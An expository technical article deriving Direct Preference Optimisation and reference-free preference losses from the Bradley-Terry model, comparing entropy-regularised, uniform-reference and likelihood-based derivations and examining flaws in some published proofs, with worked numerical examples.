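# Reference-free preference optimisation with likelihood margins, and how it differs from DPO

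## Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

Preference optimisation trains generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, on comparisons between outputs. Each training example contains a prompt, two outputs and a judgement of which output is better, and training widens the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to the two. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), for language models. DPO measures the gap relative to a second, frozen model, usually a copy of the trained model from before this stage began. Later, reference-free methods measure it using only the model being trained. Both approaches are based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

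Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. They then usually train it on example answers from experts, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both stages require good text to imitate. Later training can use comparisons between answers instead, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

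### The log-likelihood of an output

A language model handles text as tokens, units that may be whole words or fragments such as "-ing". Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of a whole output y of m tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

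The letter π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of an output, log π(y | x), is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For example, a three-token output with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-likelihood of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). Every token adds a number at or below zero, so long outputs generally have much lower log-likelihoods than short ones, whatever their quality. Supervised fine-tuning raises this sum for the experts' answers.

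A preference pair contains two outputs for the same prompt, one preferred over the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred output, written y_w (for "win"), suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The dispreferred output, y_l (for "lose"), advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Often the fine-tuned model generates both outputs and a person chooses between them, but software can also make the choice. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model, to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, then used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs per opening.

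### From scores to preferences

A bare choice between two answers has no scale attached. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one by assuming that each output has a hidden score r(x, y), often called its reward, and that the scores fix the odds of each choice. Writing r_w and r_l for the scores of the two outputs in a pair,

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_w) leads from the middle expression to the last. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

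One derivation of the formula, set out by Zeng and colleagues, assumes that an annotator perceives each output's score plus a random error and picks the output with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail), the probability that the annotator picks y_w is exactly σ(r_w − r_l).

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to both changes no prediction. Neither does adding an amount f(x) that varies from prompt to prompt, because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt:

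σ((r_w + f(x)) − (r_l + f(x))) = σ(r_w − r_l)

Comparisons therefore show only how good the answers to a prompt are relative to one another, not whether they are good or bad overall. A unique set of scores usually requires fixing the score of one output by convention. The derivation of DPO relies on the fact that only score differences matter, because a term in the reward that depends only on the prompt then cancels when two outputs are compared.

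To estimate scores from data, one looks for those under which the recorded choices are most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

The table gives the loss at three values of the difference r_w − r_l. The last column gives the rate at which the loss falls as this difference grows, which equals σ(r_l − r_w).

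| r_w − r_l | Predicted chance that y_w wins | Loss | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

A pair scored in the wrong order by 2 has about seventeen times the loss of a pair scored in the right order by 2, and about seven times the effect on the next update. The loss never reaches zero. If many annotators judge the same pair and 88% of them choose one output, the average loss is lowest at a difference of 2, because the minority's votes add a penalty that grows with the difference. In general, the minimum lies at the log-odds of the true preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this result for the DPO loss. If a pair has only one vote, nothing in its own loss stops the difference from growing.

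### From reward maximisation to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard home of this loss was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a separate network, the reward model, to compute r(x, y), and then trained the policy to produce outputs with high rewards. The policy's objective for each prompt is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E denotes the average over outputs that the policy generates. The reference model π_ref is normally the checkpoint that supervised fine-tuning produced. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another: here, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and the constant β > 0 sets the price of disagreement. Without the penalty, a policy could drift to outputs on which the reward model is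 unreliable, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

Generated text consists of discrete choices, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They use reinforcement learning instead, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly generates outputs, scores them and adjusts the policy. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this procedure keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

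Rafailov and colleagues avoided the reinforcement learning by solving the maximisation on paper. Written out for one prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over outputs from π. Dividing by −β turns it into something to minimise, the average of

log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β

The reward can move inside the logarithm, which gives log of π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is not a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one over all outputs. Call its sum Z(x), and divide by it:

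π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of this new distribution, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_r. The optimal policy is therefore π_r, which is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The scaling factors are then 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, so the weights are 0.8 and 1.478, and their sum, Z, is 2.278. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.351 and B a probability of 0.649.

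With real text nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible output. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and at that size the outputs of exactly 100 tokens already number more than 10^510. The way round is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

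The term β log Z(x) remains incomputable, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores any such term. In the two-answer case, β log(π_r/π_ref) is −0.412 for A and 0.588 for B. Both fall short of the true rewards by 0.412, which is β log Z, and the difference between them is exactly 1, as it should be. Substituting the expression for r into the Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives

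P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π_r(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_r(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

The reward has dropped out, and the annotators' choices now depend directly on two language models, one frozen and one unknown. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of the unknown optimum and applying the maximum-likelihood loss yields DPO:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

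DPO uses β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the score, called the implicit reward because no separate reward model computes it. Restricting scores to this form loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if π_ref gives every output nonzero probability, any reward function has exactly one counterpart of this form that differs from it only by a function of the prompt.

Regrouping the logarithms shows what a program has to calculate:

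L_DPO = −log σ(β · ((log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) − (log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x))))

The likelihood margin is the difference of log-likelihoods under π. The same difference under π_ref is constant for each pair because the reference model never changes. Training normally starts with the two models identical, so every pair begins in the middle row of the table, with a difference of 0 and a loss of 0.693. The DPO paper uses β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At β = 0.1, an implicit-reward difference of 2 requires the margin to grow by 20, which multiplies the odds of y_w against y_l by e²⁰, or roughly 485 million. Spread over answers of a few hundred tokens, this is a modest change at each token.

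Differentiating the loss gives an update along ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x), weighted by β times the rate of fall in the table. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order count most, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly count. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because, when they maximised the log-likelihood of y_w and minimised that of y_l without it, the model's summaries degenerated into strings of a single repeated word. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

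### What the derivation assumes

The algebra behind DPO is exact, but it links the DPO loss to reward maximisation only if annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, the policy can reach the optimum, and there is enough data to identify that optimum.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero for any three outputs, and Wills and colleagues use this rule as an exact test of whether preferences fit the model. Suppose that annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A must beat C by 2, or 88% of the time. If annotators in fact prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though all three majority preferences fit the ranking A, B, C. A larger network does not help, because it still has to express preferences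 as differences between scores.

When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the Bradley-Terry model nearest to the true preferences in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The result therefore depends partly on which comparisons were collected. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows, without assuming Bradley-Terry preferences, that DPO produces the reference model reweighted according to the ratio between the distribution of chosen outputs and that of rejected ones. This policy may be far from the one that RLHF would find.

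The closed-form solution to the maximisation also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each output separately. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are outputs, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small example in which this makes the policy worse. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If most comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1, DPO raises θ to separate them, which also lowers the probability of the response worth 3. The trained policy favours the second-best response and earns less on average than the untrained one, even with unlimited data and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry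 model exactly. The example requires a large β and a lopsided mix of comparisons, so it proves that this failure can happen but doesn't show how common it is in large models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that the optimal policy must give y_w a higher probability than y_l. None of the steps above uses this condition. In the two-answer case, if the reward of B is halved to 0.5, every equation still holds, but the optimal policy still gives A about 60% because the reference model favoured A so heavily. The condition ensures that a policy at the optimum ranks the preferred output first, which readers of the DPO loss may wrongly take for granted.

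Only outputs that appear in a comparison enter the loss. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an output from one pair with an output from the other, then adding the same constant to the scores of A and B leaves the fit unchanged, and we cannot tell from the data whether A is better than C. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons needed depends on how well they connect the outputs and on how large the score differences are. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives guarantees for DPO that similarly require the loss to have a unique minimum and the sampling scheme to put enough weight on informative pairs. Any collection of comparisons covers only a small fraction of the outputs a language model could produce, so the probabilities of most outputs after training depend on how the network generalises from the few that annotators saw.

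## Deriving a likelihood margin without a reference model

Removing the reference model's terms from the DPO loss leaves

L = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x))

Without the reference model, the implicit reward of an output is β log π(y | x), and the loss depends on the policy only through the likelihood margin. Training needs one model in memory instead of two. DPO's derivation does not permit dropping the reference model, because log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) differs from pair to pair and so does not cancel. Other derivations replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, make the reference model uniform, or assume that annotators choose between outputs according to their likelihood. They all reach the same formula, but some of the published proofs do not hold as stated.

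### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −E[log π(y | x)], measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is zero if the policy always produces the same output. With N possible outputs it reaches its maximum, log N, when all of them are equally likely. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a framework older than large language models, adds entropy to the quantity that the policy maximises:

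E[r(x, y)] + β · H(π)

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this objective leads to the reference-free loss by the same steps that lead from the KL-penalised objective to DPO. The only difference is that π_ref drops out of the optimal policy, which becomes

π_r(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is now the sum of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs. Solving for the reward gives

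r(x, y) = β log π_r(y | x) + β log Z(x)

The last term, which depends only on the prompt, again cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula and leaves the loss above. The cancellation requires two outputs for the same prompt. A method that learns from individually scored outputs has to learn this term as a separate function, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains.

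The example from the previous section shows how the result differs from DPO. Answers A and B have rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. Without a reference model, the weights are 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, so the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.119 and B a probability of 0.881. The implicit rewards, β log π, are −1.063 and −0.063, which differ by exactly 1. With a reference model that gave A a probability of 0.8, the optimal probabilities were 0.351 and 0.649, and the implicit rewards also differed by 1. Both policies therefore imply that annotators choose B 73% of the time.

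This holds generally. Liu and colleagues prove that, for every reward function, some policy has an implicit reward β log π(y | x) that differs from it only by a function of the prompt. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, add that there is only one such policy. If β log π and β log π′ differed by f(x), then π′ would equal π multiplied by exp(f(x)/β), and since both distributions must sum to one, f(x) has to be zero. The reference-free loss can thus fit any preferences that DPO can fit. The two losses only disagree about which policy goes with them:

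π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · π_free(y | x)

where π_free is the policy that fits the same preferences without a reference model. In the example, multiplying 0.119 by 0.8 and 0.881 by 0.2, then rescaling the products to sum to one, gives back 0.351 and 0.649. Whether it is an improvement to drop the factor π_ref depends on whether the reference model's probabilities contain something useful that the annotators' choices do not.

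A similar derivation appeared earlier in work on robot control. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume that people compare sequences of actions by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of optimal behaviour, rather than by reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, and two short clips both end before it gets there. The rewards are equal, but a person would still favour the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the negated regret of an action equals β times the log-probability that the optimal policy gives that action. If the actions are tokens and later ones count as much as earlier ones, these terms sum to β log π(y | x), which gives the same reference-free loss.

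For complete answers to the same prompt, the regret and reward accounts coincide. The negated regret of a token is its reward plus the value of the text once the token is added, minus the value of the text before it, where value means the best achievable total of future reward and entropy bonus. Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave r(x, y) − β log Z(x), which differs from the reward only by a function of the prompt. The choice between regret and reward matters for fragments that begin in different situations, such as clips of a robot, but not for the preference pairs in this report, which are two outputs for one prompt.

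The algebra in the maximum-entropy derivation is as sound as DPO's, and the derivation makes the same assumptions about annotators and the policy's flexibility. Its weak point is the objective. Like the KL penalty, an entropy bonus discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, but it rewards spreading probability over random strings as much as over good answers.

### Two kinds of uniform reference model

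Another derivation keeps the DPO loss but sets the reference model π_ref to a uniform distribution U. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) uses it for machine translation, to avoid storing and running two models, which DPO requires. Because U gives both responses the same probability, log U(y_w | x) and log U(y_l | x) cancel, which leaves the reference-free loss.

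If U gives the same probability, 1/N, to each of N complete outputs, this is the maximum-entropy derivation in another form, because

KL(π ‖ U) = log N − H(π)

Penalising the distance from U and rewarding entropy then differ only by a constant. No distribution can give equal probability to infinitely many strings, so N must be finite, which requires a limit on length. A uniform distribution is also an odd language model, because it almost always generates text up to that limit. With a vocabulary of V = 128,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens, only about one string in 128,000 is shorter than the limit.

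Language models generate text token by token, and a uniform language model would more naturally give each token a probability of 1/V at every step. An output of |y| tokens then has log-likelihood

log U(y | x) = −|y| log V

and long outputs are far less likely than short ones. Putting this reference model into DPO gives a difference of implicit rewards equal to

β(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) + β(|y_w| − |y_l|) log V

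The extra term vanishes only when both outputs have the same length. For V = 128,000, log V is about 11.8, so each token of difference in length contributes 11.8β. Because KL(π ‖ U) = −H(π) + E[|y|] log V, the corresponding objective is reward plus entropy minus a length penalty. The penalty is β log V for every token the policy generates, or 1.18 units of reward per token at β = 0.1.

The effect on training is large. The table shows the difference in implicit rewards, with the loss in brackets, for two hypothetical outputs of 220 and 200 tokens. The tokens in each output have an average log-probability of −1 under the policy, and β is 0.1.

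| Reference model | y_w is the longer output | y_l is the longer output |
|---|---|---|
| None, or uniform over whole outputs | −2.0 (2.127) | 2.0 (0.127) |
| Uniform over tokens | 21.5 (below 10⁻⁹) | −21.5 (21.5) |
| Uniform over tokens, with length normalisation | 0 (0.693) | 0 (0.693) |

Longer outputs start with a lower implicit reward when there is no reference model, but with a much higher one when the reference is the token-by-token uniform model, because the policy gives each token of ordinary text a far higher probability than random choice does. The same pair can therefore count as badly wrong under one version of "DPO with a uniform reference" and as almost perfectly learned under the other. Dividing every log-likelihood by the output's length removes the conflict, since (1/|y|) log U(y | x) is −log V for every output and cancels.

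Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *AlphaDPO* and state as a theorem that DPO with a uniform reference model is the same as SimPO, a reference-free loss that uses length-normalised log-likelihoods and subtracts a constant target margin γ. They define U token by token, as above, and identify γ with β(log U(y_w | x) − log U(y_l | x)), which equals β(|y_l| − |y_w|) log V. This γ changes from pair to pair, and at β = 0.1 each token of difference in length changes it by 1.18. In their proof, they argue that it is constant because y_w and y_l come from "distinct subsets of the vocabulary". But two answers to one question share many of their words, and even if they shared none, every token would still have probability 1/V, so γ would still depend on the lengths.

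Applying length normalisation to the reference model as well as to the policy makes γ zero. The theorem then establishes only that SimPO without its target margin equals length-normalised DPO with a token-by-token uniform reference, so the margin needs a separate justification. Çağatan and Akgün reach a similar conclusion through an argument about entropy, and describe both length normalisation and the target margin as "post-hoc empirical modifications" that do not follow from the derivation. Wu and colleagues choose γ by trying several values, so their experiments do not depend on the theorem.

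### The upper bound in Contrastive Preference Optimization

Setting the reference model to a uniform distribution for convenience does not explain why the result should train a good model. Xu and colleagues therefore also try to connect the reference-free loss to DPO with an excellent reference model. They call this model π_w and describe it as an ideal policy that matches the distribution of preferred outputs. Their theorem states that, for some constant C,

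L(π; π_w) + C ≤ L(π; U)

where L(π; π_w) is the DPO loss with π_w as the reference and L(π; U) is the reference-free loss. If it held, then lowering the reference-free loss would lower a ceiling on this DPO loss.

The proof assumes that π_w(y_w | x) = 1 and that π_w(y_l | x) lies anywhere between 0 and 1. These assumptions conflict because the probabilities of all outputs for a prompt sum to one, so if y_w has probability 1, y_l has probability 0. The constant C, which is the average of β log π_w(y_l | x), is then minus infinity, while the DPO loss on the left is plus infinity, so their sum is undefined. Assuming π_w(y_w | x) = 1 is also strange for translation, where a sentence usually has several good renderings and no distribution can give each of them probability 1.

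A weaker version of the theorem is true. Write s for β times the policy's likelihood margin and d for β times the reference model's margin on the same pair. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(d − s)), and subtracting d from it gives

log(1 + e^(d − s)) − d = log(e^(−d) + e^(−s))

The reference-free loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), is at least as large as the expression on the right whenever d ≥ 0, because then e^(−d) ≤ 1. The bound holds with a finite constant for any reference model under which every output has nonzero probability and y_w is at least as likely as y_l in every pair, even if no output has probability 1.

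Even this condition is hard to meet. Liu and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters, of the kind that normally serve as references, on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The models gave the preferred output the higher likelihood in only about 44% of cases. Xu and colleagues have a better reference in mind, but no reference can satisfy the condition if annotators disagree. When one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the margin d is positive for one vote and negative for the other, unless the reference gives both outputs the same probability.

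Minimising an upper bound also does not necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. Suppose that 73% of annotators choose y_w, so that the log-odds are 1, and that d is also 1. The average DPO loss is then lowest at s = 2, because the optimal margin under DPO is the reference model's margin plus 1. The average reference-free loss is lowest at s = 1. These solutions move further apart as the reference model separates the two outputs better. Xu and colleagues assume the limit where d grows without bound, in which the left-hand side of the inequality tends to −s. The theorem then reduces to log(1 + e^(−s)) ≥ −s, which is true for every s and so gives no information about an ideal policy.

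Their experiments support the approximation better than the proof does. They trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model with an SFT term added to each loss, and graded the translations with XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. DPO with the SFT term scored 89.05 into English and 93.53 out of English, while the reference-free loss with the same term scored 89.11 and 94.05. DPO without the SFT term scored 86.58 and 92.25. In this task, removing the reference model did not lower the scores when the SFT term was present, but the comparison does not include the reference-free loss on its own.

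Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) nevertheless rely on the theorem in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* to justify using a uniform reference model. They then replace each log-likelihood with its per-token average to match how models generate text. The original inequality concerns whole-output log-likelihoods, so it would not cover this averaging even if its proof were sound.

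### Likelihood as the annotator's score

It is also possible to do without a reward-maximisation objective. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, begin with the annotator. They assume that each annotator has an implicit preference distribution p*, which assigns a share of preference to every possible output, and that the annotator chooses between two outputs in proportion to their shares:

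P(A preferred to B) = p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B))

This is known in psychology as the Luce choice rule, and it is the Bradley-Terry model with log p* as the score. If the trained model's own log-likelihood is used as the score, fitting the annotators' choices makes π equal to p*. No normalising constant needs to cancel, because π already sums to one, and no reinforcement learning is involved. Training on preferences becomes the ordinary statistical problem of estimating a distribution, except that it is estimated from comparisons between points rather than from samples.

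Dumoulin and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated annotator with preferences over the numbers from −10 to 10. The annotator's distribution had 40% of its mass in a narrow peak around −2.5 and 60% in a wider one around 2.5. They drew 32,768 pairs of numbers at random, generated the annotator's choices and trained a small network to predict them. After rescaling, the network's scores closely reproduced both peaks.

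This version of the argument sets β = 1. Other values change what the policy learns, because β log π = log p* + constant makes π proportional to p* raised to the power 1/β. A small β therefore turns mild preferences into near-certain behaviour. At β = 0.1, if annotators choose one output over another 73% of the time, the policy becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to produce the preferred output as the other. In the entropy derivation, β sets how strongly the objective rewards randomness, whereas here it is a sharpening factor that the developer applies to the annotator's distribution.

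The assumption about choices can fail in ordinary circumstances. Suppose that half of the annotators assign shares of 80%, 10% and 10% to outputs A, B and C, and the other half assign 10%, 80% and 10%. Each group follows the Luce rule exactly. Together, they choose A over C in 69% of comparisons, the average of 89% and 50%. They choose B over C just as often, and split evenly between A and B. The distribution that fits these figures gives A and B 41% each and C 18%, nearly twice the 10% that every annotator assigned to C. Dumoulin and colleagues warn of this kind of error when a single model learns from people with different views.

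Recovering p* also requires comparisons between all possible outputs, so their theorem assumes that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. Hejna and colleagues note that with a finite dataset, many policies can achieve the same lowest loss, including some that give most of their probability to behaviour absent from the data. If annotators compared only A and B, the loss would constrain the ratio between the probabilities of A and B but not the probability of a third output, C. If the annotators chose A 73% of the time, probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0 for A, B and C would fit perfectly, and so would about 0.007, 0.003 and 0.99.

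### Long gibberish and the need for fluency

The gap between these derivations and practical language modelling is clearest when the possible outputs include all strings, as they do for a language model. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives roughly 10^511 strings of at most 100 tokens. If 100 different tokens were acceptable at every position, which is a generous assumption, there would be 10^200 sensible answers. In this example, each sensible answer has a reward of 10, every other string has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1.

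The entropy-regularised optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), so each sensible answer is e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as each piece of gibberish. But gibberish is so much more numerous that the sensible answers have a total weight of about 10^243, against 10^511 for the rest. The optimal policy therefore produces a sensible answer about once in 10^267 attempts and otherwise writes long gibberish, even though the reward identifies good answers without error and the policy maximises its objective exactly.

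Sensible answers would need a reward 715β higher than that of gibberish, or 71.5 higher in this example, to receive half of the probability. The required gap grows by about 7.2β with each additional token, so if the reward is bounded, gibberish receives most of the probability once responses are long enough. Çağatan and Akgün encountered a milder form of this problem when they trained language models with an entropy bonus. A policy can increase the bonus by writing longer responses, so they divided it by response length.

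DPO's reference model prevents this outcome. The optimal policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and π_ref is a fine-tuned language model that gives gibberish almost no probability. If every sensible answer has at least as high a reward as any gibberish string, gibberish cannot have a larger share of the optimal policy than of the reference model, however long the strings are.

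An entropy bonus causes less trouble when every possible output is well formed. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) uses the entropy-regularised objective for problems of this type, such as finding a short route. There are about 10^17 routes that start in one city and visit 19 others, and all of them are usable, though most are long. A reward gap of about 40β outweighs their number. Text has no comparable restriction to well-formed outputs unless a language model supplies one.

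Hejna and colleagues point out that adding the log-probability from a reference distribution to the reward turns the entropy objective into the KL-penalised one. Maximising the average of r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) with an entropy bonus is the same as maximising the average of r(x, y) with a KL penalty. The reference-free loss can therefore lead to the same policy as DPO, but only if the scores behind the annotators' choices already include the term β log π_ref(y | x). The implicit reward then has to encode fluency as well as preference, and the fluency term grows in magnitude with every token.

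Annotators' choices cannot reveal scores on that scale. A gap of 71.5 means that an annotator would choose gibberish over a sensible answer once in about 10^31 comparisons, and no dataset could distinguish that from once in a million. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the gap to 7.15, or one such choice in about 1,300 comparisons, which is measurable, but for answers of 1,000 tokens the gap is again 71.5. Preference datasets also rarely contain gibberish. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 instructions with four answers each, all written by language models and scored by GPT-4. Comparisons between fluent answers contain almost no information about how improbable a random string should be.

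Models trained with the reference-free loss still write fluently. Liu and colleagues applied it without an SFT term, length normalisation or a target margin to a fine-tuned version of the language model Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, the score rose from 7.6 to 12.8, while DPO reached 16.3. Average output length rose from 205 to 744, compared with 359 for DPO. When asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, the model wrote a coherent but overlong one with a list of suggested toppings.

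These results came from β = 100, the best value found for this loss and 10,000 times the best value for DPO. Read literally, the entropy derivation implies that the optimal policy is nearly uniform over all strings at such a large β, so the trained model must have been very far from that optimum. Liu and colleagues suggest that higher entropy helped to prevent degeneration. Another possible explanation is the shape of the loss. At β = 100, a likelihood margin of only 0.05 gives a difference of 5 in implicit reward and a loss of 0.007, so a pair almost stops influencing training as soon as y_w is slightly more likely than y_l. Training would then do little to move the likelihoods far from their starting values, and the model would keep the fluency of its supervised fine-tuning, even though no term in the loss refers to that checkpoint.

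## What the reference model does in DPO

The reference model contributes one fixed number to the DPO loss for each preference pair:

γ_ref = β log π_ref(y_w | x) − β log π_ref(y_l | x)

With this notation, the DPO loss becomes

L_DPO = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x) − γ_ref)

The DPO loss is the reference-free loss with a separate target for each pair. The target is positive if the reference model gives y_w a higher likelihood than y_l, and negative if it gives y_w a lower one. Setting every target to zero recovers the reference-free loss. Since the targets never change, a developer can compute them before training and then remove the reference model from memory. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) note in *SimPO* that DPO could then be as memory-efficient as their reference-free method, though standard implementations keep both models loaded.

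### One set of preferences, three policies

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, and β is 1. The reference-free loss is lowest when the policy's odds of A over B are also 4 to 1, while the DPO loss is lowest when they are 4 times the reference model's odds.

| Loss | π_ref(A) | π_ref(B) | π(A)/π(B) at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free | any | any | 4 |
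| DPO | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 |

In the second row, the policy produces A and B equally often, even though four in five annotators prefer A. Its implicit rewards still fit the votes exactly, because training has quadrupled the odds of A. Preferences determine the size of this change in DPO, but the odds themselves in the reference-free loss.

For other values of β, the DPO optimum is

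π(A)/π(B) = 4^(1/β) · π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

At β = 0.1 the first factor is about a million, so a reference model that favours B by 4 to 1 hardly matters. But the reference model can favour one whole answer over another by much more than that. If y_w is 20 tokens longer than y_l and each token has an average log-probability of −1, the log-probability of y_w starts 20 below that of y_l. The same 80% preference adds (log 4)/0.1 ≈ 13.9 to the likelihood margin, so at the optimum y_w is still about 6 below.

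Like the reference-free loss, DPO does not determine the probability of an answer that nobody has compared with the others. Suppose the reference model in the second row gives its remaining probability of 0.5 to such an answer, C. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for A, B and C give the same loss as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98.

The DPO loss does not by itself keep C near its reference probability. In the derivation of DPO, the KL penalty gives a unique optimal policy only for a given reward function, and the data contain no information about the reward of C. If C has a probability of 0.98, its implicit reward is log(0.98/0.5) ≈ 0.67, while that of A is log(0.01/0.1) ≈ −2.30. A reward function that puts C about 3 points above A fits the votes as well as any other.

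### Which pairs have the most influence

The DPO loss and the reference-free loss push the policy in the same direction on each pair, but they weight the pairs differently. If m is the policy's likelihood margin, the weights are

- DPO: σ(γ_ref − βm)
- reference-free: σ(−βm)

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so βm = γ_ref and DPO gives every pair a weight of 1/2. The reference-free loss gives more weight to misranked pairs, in which y_l is more likely than y_w. The table follows two pairs at β = 1, with starting margins of −3 and 3.

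| Growth in margin since the start | DPO, either pair | Reference-free, started at −3 | Reference-free, started at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.001 |

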